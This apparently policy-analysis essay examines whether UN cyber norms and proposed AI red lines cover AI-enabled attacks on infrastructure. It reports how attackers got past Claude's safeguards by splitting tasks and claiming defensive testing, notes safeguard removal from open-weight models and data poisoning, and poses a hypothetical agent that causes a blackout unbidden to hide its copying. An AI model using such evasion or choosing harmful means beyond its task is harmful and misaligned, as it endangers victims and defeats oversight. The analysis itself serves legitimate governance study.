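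The United States is the main obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). That month, he did agree with China's President Xi to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which could help in a crisis but does not prohibit anything (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

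### Will states meet the end-2026 deadline?

Governments will almost certainly not reach the agreement the Call seeks in 2026. The organisers' own plan for the year was more modest, and would be met if a General Assembly resolution welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or if a group of willing countries launched treaty talks. The September statement by the 21 countries is the closest governments have come, and it did not start negotiations.

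The General Assembly can act by majority vote, so a single state could not block such a resolution as it could in the Global Mechanism. But a resolution can pass while many states still disagree with it. In November 2026, one of the Assembly's committees voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union both objected. The draft they opposed was much milder than a prohibition.

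Guterres is now working to a later date. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this should involve common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so holding states to that timetable will be up to his successor.

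## Do AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure need new rules?

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, including finding flaws, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. The hackers stepped in at only a handful of decision points. They had got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model it was doing defensive testing. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The purpose was espionage, and Anthropic reported no interruption of services.

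Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in health care and the emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless they paid. Claude helped decide what to steal and how much to demand, but it did not shut anything down.

Neither campaign, as Anthropic describes it, breached norm 13(f), the UN norm against damaging or impairing critical infrastructure. The espionage did not stop a service, and nothing suggests that a state backed the extortion. The same would be true if human hackers had done all the work. Most of the gaps that AI-enabled attacks expose, including these, predate AI. The one new problem is that an AI agent can cause harm as part of its plan without any person having chosen that harm. AI also greatly widens an old gap: the norms expect very little of the state where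 a dangerous tool is built.

### The case that existing rules are enough

At the Global Mechanism's plenary in July 2026, Brazil said the 11 norms had stayed relevant through a decade of rapid innovation because they focus "on actions rather than on specific technologies". Norm 13(f) does not mention malware or any other tool, so it applies in the same way whether an AI agent or a team of hackers causes a blackout. Botswana said the norms, the UN Charter and existing law were together sufficient to govern state conduct, according to the United Nations transcript. It was more concerned that developing countries lack the technical capacity to protect their infrastructure, which a new norm on AI would not fix.

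International law also applies regardless of the tool used. Whether an operation violates a state's sovereignty depends on its effect on systems in that state's territory. Intervention means coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, such as its energy policy. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that whether an operation is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects". The legal researcher Nuno Marques notes that Australia, Estonia, France and the United States apply similar reasoning to decide when a cyber operation is a use of force. Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for what its agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions.

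The ICRC's *Cyber operations and harmful information* cites the Court's view that the law of war also covers all kinds of weapons, including future ones. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) adds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy note from the Hague think tank HCSS, found no significant opposition to applying existing law to military AI, but warned that AI makes legal responsibility harder to determine.

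States' agreement on the details is easy to overstate. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counts only 37 states with published positions on how international law applies in cyberspace. The EU told the July plenary that over 100 states had published positions, individually or collectively. The EU's count is higher because it includes regional positions, and its own 27 members and the African Union's 55 make up most of the total.

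The EU took this as a sign that existing law is fit for purpose. The figure shows that just over half of UN members have accepted in writing that the law applies. But a regional text can leave its members' differences unresolved, and South Africa called such papers valuable but "non-exhaustive". In the same debate, Switzerland's group of 33 states said that important questions about applying the law remain open. According to the UN transcript, the group wants to discuss sovereignty, intervention, state responsibility, due diligence, the use of force, the law of war and human rights. A government whose power grid had failed would need answers on most of these. But none of the topics is specific to AI, so the list is a reason to settle how existing law applies before writing separate law for AI.

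Brazil's argument is sound as it applies to tools. But 13(f) also refers to what people intend and know, through the words "intentionally" and "knowingly", and it applies only to states. AI changes how much people know about an operation while it is under way and how many people can carry one out.

### Requests to examine the question first

The second OEWG's 2025 final report sets no norm specific to AI. It lists AI among the emerging technologies that bring benefits but also create openings for malicious use, and it warns that some non-state actors "have demonstrated ICT capabilities previously only available to States".

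The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper for the Global Mechanism, quotes that warning in a passage on civilian hackers. The paper says that some AI tools can now perform complex tasks at every stage of an attack, from scouting a network to causing the final effect, and that both states and civilian hackers are adopting them. The ICRC fears indiscriminate attacks, damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation. It also warns that advanced tools with weak safeguards may reach people who do not know the law of war or ignore it.

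The ICRC wants states to reaffirm that existing humanitarian law covers operations involving AI, and then to consider whether that law is enough or "additional limits are needed". It does not ask for new law, which makes it more cautious here than on autonomous weapons, for which it has sought new binding rules since 2021.

Switzerland wants states to implement the existing norms before they develop new ones, but it asked the Global Mechanism to discuss the risks to critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI by states, state-sponsored groups and criminals. It also raised attacks on AI systems themselves, such as corrupting the data a system learns from (data poisoning). Norm 13(f) already covers a state that unlawfully poisons a grid operator's AI system to cut the power. The African Union Commission asked the first thematic group to prioritize AI, infrastructure protection and international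 law.

The cyber norms may also influence the separate talks on military AI, which began with states' first informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, according to GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a UNIDIR study published in September, examines what such talks could learn from ICT security about cooperation, accountability and building confidence between states. Borrowing from norms that states have already accepted would save time. But many of the worries about military AI concern accidents, which a norm modelled on 13(f) might not cover because 13(f) uses the word "intentionally".

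### The case for new rules

At the July plenary, China put AI first among the areas where it said new norms are needed. It said AI has a profound effect on both cyber attack and cyber defence, and called for "a barrier for the frontier AI models" to guard against security and geopolitical risks. It also proposed developing the norms on critical infrastructure.

The AI proposal resembles a red line because it would restrict the models themselves as well as what states do with them. China did not explain what the barrier would be. It could limit what models can do, require safeguards against misuse, or control who gets access. In the same speech, China objected to breaking up supply chains for political reasons, so it probably does not mean a barrier that keeps other countries from using the best models. Any limit on open-weight models would heavily affect Chinese companies, which publish the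 strongest ones.

Another delegation, probably Morocco, said the list of norms should not be "set in stone", given new technologies such as AI, and asked the thematic groups for concrete proposals. The automatic transcript labels the speaker as Bangladesh, but Morocco was next on the chair's list. Thailand is open to discussing additional norms for emerging threats, as long as they do not demand more than states can manage or become a means of "technological exclusion". Its worry about exclusion is reasonable because it buys most of its advanced AI from abroad.

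More norms written like the existing ones might not help much. The interface paper *Cyber red flags* argues that the existing norms can be "prohibitively ambiguous" from a technical and operational perspective, and uses norm 13(f) as an example. It says policymakers need guidance concrete enough to apply to real operations. A norm telling states to use AI responsibly in cyberspace would be too vague for that.

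*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that UN efforts will have limited impact as long as the main AI cyber powers are unwilling to restrain their own capabilities. China can still bring up AI for discussion. According to a United Nations transcript of the plenary's opening debate on procedure, it said that if states cannot agree on topics for the first thematic group, each should be free to raise what it considers important. New Zealand and Kiribati wanted a short list, and South Korea suggested ransomware and critical infrastructure. Even if states chose South Korea's topics, China could raise AI under critical infrastructure, but adopting a norm would still require consensus.

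### A spy agent that causes a blackout

Suppose an intelligence agency sends an AI agent into a foreign power company's network to copy documents. The agent reaches a control system, changes a setting, and half a million people lose power for two days. Nobody at the agency wanted the outage.

The agency's government cannot escape responsibility by saying that the software acted alone, because the agency is part of the state and chose to deploy the agent. Marques argues that international law increasingly judges cyber operations by their effects and by what the state could reasonably have foreseen, rather than by what officials intended. He cites Stuxnet, malware reportedly designed for specific industrial control systems, which spread well beyond them. By the same reasoning, a state that releases an agent near a grid's controls without adequate testing or supervision should be held responsible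 for a blackout it causes. Tampering by someone else would excuse the state only if it was highly sophisticated or unprecedented.

The argument about who is responsible is convincing, but responsibility also requires a broken rule. States disagree about whether such a blackout would violate sovereignty. It would count as a use of force only if the harm was severe enough. Unlawful intervention is the hardest to argue because it requires coercion, and it is difficult to coerce a government by accident. These disagreements would be the same if a human spy had changed the setting. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin calls state responsibility for military AI relatively underexplored, so states have less legal analysis to draw on than they might expect.

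The agency could not rely on the word "knowingly" in norm 13(f), because it applies to supporting an operation, and here the state conducted the operation. The defence would rest on "intentionally". As with runaway malware, an accidental blackout falls outside the norm if that word covers impairment as well as damage.

An AI agent, unlike runaway malware, can cause a blackout as a means to the goal it was given. Suppose its logs show that it cut the power so that the company's engineers would not notice the copying. The blackout then served the agency's goal, though no official chose it or knew of it. The agency could be said to have intended the blackout because it set the goal and left the means to the agent, but one could equally argue that only people have intentions and that no person intended this. The norm's drafters had no reason to consider whether such an act is intentional.

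States could settle this without a new norm by agreeing on guidance, as the 2021 experts did for other parts of the text. The guidance could say that a state breaches 13(f) if it deploys an autonomous system knowing that unlawful impairment is a likely result. That would cover reckless deployment without making every accident a breach. The guidance would need consensus in the Global Mechanism, where states have yet to finish even a voluntary checklist.

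The victim would also have to find out who was behind the blackout and whether it was deliberate. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaigns in such detail because the attackers had used its service. If an agency runs its own model, nobody outside the government has the records. The victim would then be unable to tell whether a claim of accident was true, and a government that has just lost part of its grid during a crisis may assume the blackout was deliberate.

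The law of war would apply in wartime, but the ICRC lists as unresolved whether an operation that disrupts a system without physically damaging it counts as an "attack". If it does not, some of the most important protections for civilians may not apply to an operation that causes a blackout without physical damage. This question arises for operations carried out by people as well as by AI.

The red lines avoid the problem of intent, but they lead to different results. The IDAIS line would forbid the agent even before anyone used it, if it could cause serious losses autonomously. Russell's example, a ban on AI systems breaking into computers without authorisation, would cover the intrusion even if the power had stayed on. The Global Call website's example probably would not apply, because the agency kept the agent under its own control and did not release it. A national security exemption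 would free the agency from all three.

### Criminals, an open-weight model and a water utility

Suppose that criminals in one country download an open-weight model built in another, remove its safeguards, use it to shut down a water utility in a third, and demand a ransom.

Norm 13(f) does not apply, because no state conducted or knowingly supported the attack. Under norm 13(c), the country where the criminals live should not knowingly allow "internationally wrongful acts" from its territory. The word "knowingly" works here much as the experts intended, because the victim state can notify that country's government, which then knows about the attack.

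If an AI model can carry out an attack in a few hours, the attack may be over before a request for help reaches the right official. The host government can still arrest the criminals and help prevent the next attack, but it is too late to keep the water running. Human attackers can also be quick, so the problem isn't new, but AI could make it much worse for a small country with only a few people handling incidents.

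The phrase "internationally wrongful acts" in 13(c) poses an older difficulty. South Africa gave the plenary the standard legal definition, an act that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its obligations. Acts by criminals working for themselves do not meet this definition, but many governments read 13(c) more broadly. Ukraine applied it to ransomware groups in Russia, and Switzerland said states should not be safe havens for criminal groups. A victim state can also rely on 13(h), which deals with requests for help and avoids the problem by covering "malicious" acts.

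The consequences of ignoring the victim's request depend on whether due diligence is a legal obligation. Japan told the plenary that it is, which would let the victim state take countermeasures against a government that was able to act but refused. Vanuatu asked for further discussion of what reasonable diligence looks like for states at different levels of development, which matters because a government without trained investigators may be willing to help but unable to. The duty is firmer in armed conflict, where the ICRC says states must take appropriate measures to stop civilian hackers on their territory from violating the law of war.

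Attribution is somewhat easier than in the blackout case, since the victim has to locate the criminals but does not have to prove that a government backed them. An open-weight model makes locating them harder. Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits, such as the way they write code or the mistakes in their ransom notes, and criminals can use a model to hide both. Also, no AI company has records of what the criminals asked the model to do.

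The existing rules place the weakest obligations on the country where the model was built. Its territory played no part in the attack, because the criminals downloaded the model and ran it elsewhere. A state that allows a company to publish a general-purpose model is also not knowingly supporting a particular crime. The closest norm is 13(i) of the 2015 report, which is mainly about supply chains but also says states should seek to prevent the proliferation of "malicious ICT tools and techniques". That phrase fits a ransomware kit well and might fit a version of the model retrained for hacking, but it is a stretch to apply it to a model that most people use for ordinary programming.

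This gap existed before AI. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals in England using a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and lost. The norms did not make the United States answerable for the hospitals. But that tool relied on one flaw in Windows, and Microsoft's patch stopped it on any computer where it was installed. Patching one flaw does not stop a capable AI model from looking for others. Such a model can also give criminals expertise they lack. Interpol told the plenary that AI is increasing the speed, scale and accessibility of cyberattacks, and that other malicious actors can exploit tools developed by criminals.

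A red line could apply to the developer before the model was published, if the developer's government had adopted it. Whether it covered a model that could attack a water utility would depend on its wording. The Global Call's organisers would cover AI attacks on "well-defended" critical infrastructure, but many water utilities are poorly defended, so a model too weak to attack well-defended targets could still shut one down. The organisers' broader wording, about agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", would cover such a model. The IDAIS line would cover it only if it could cause serious losses autonomously, so a model that needed the criminals' direction at each step would remain legal to publish.
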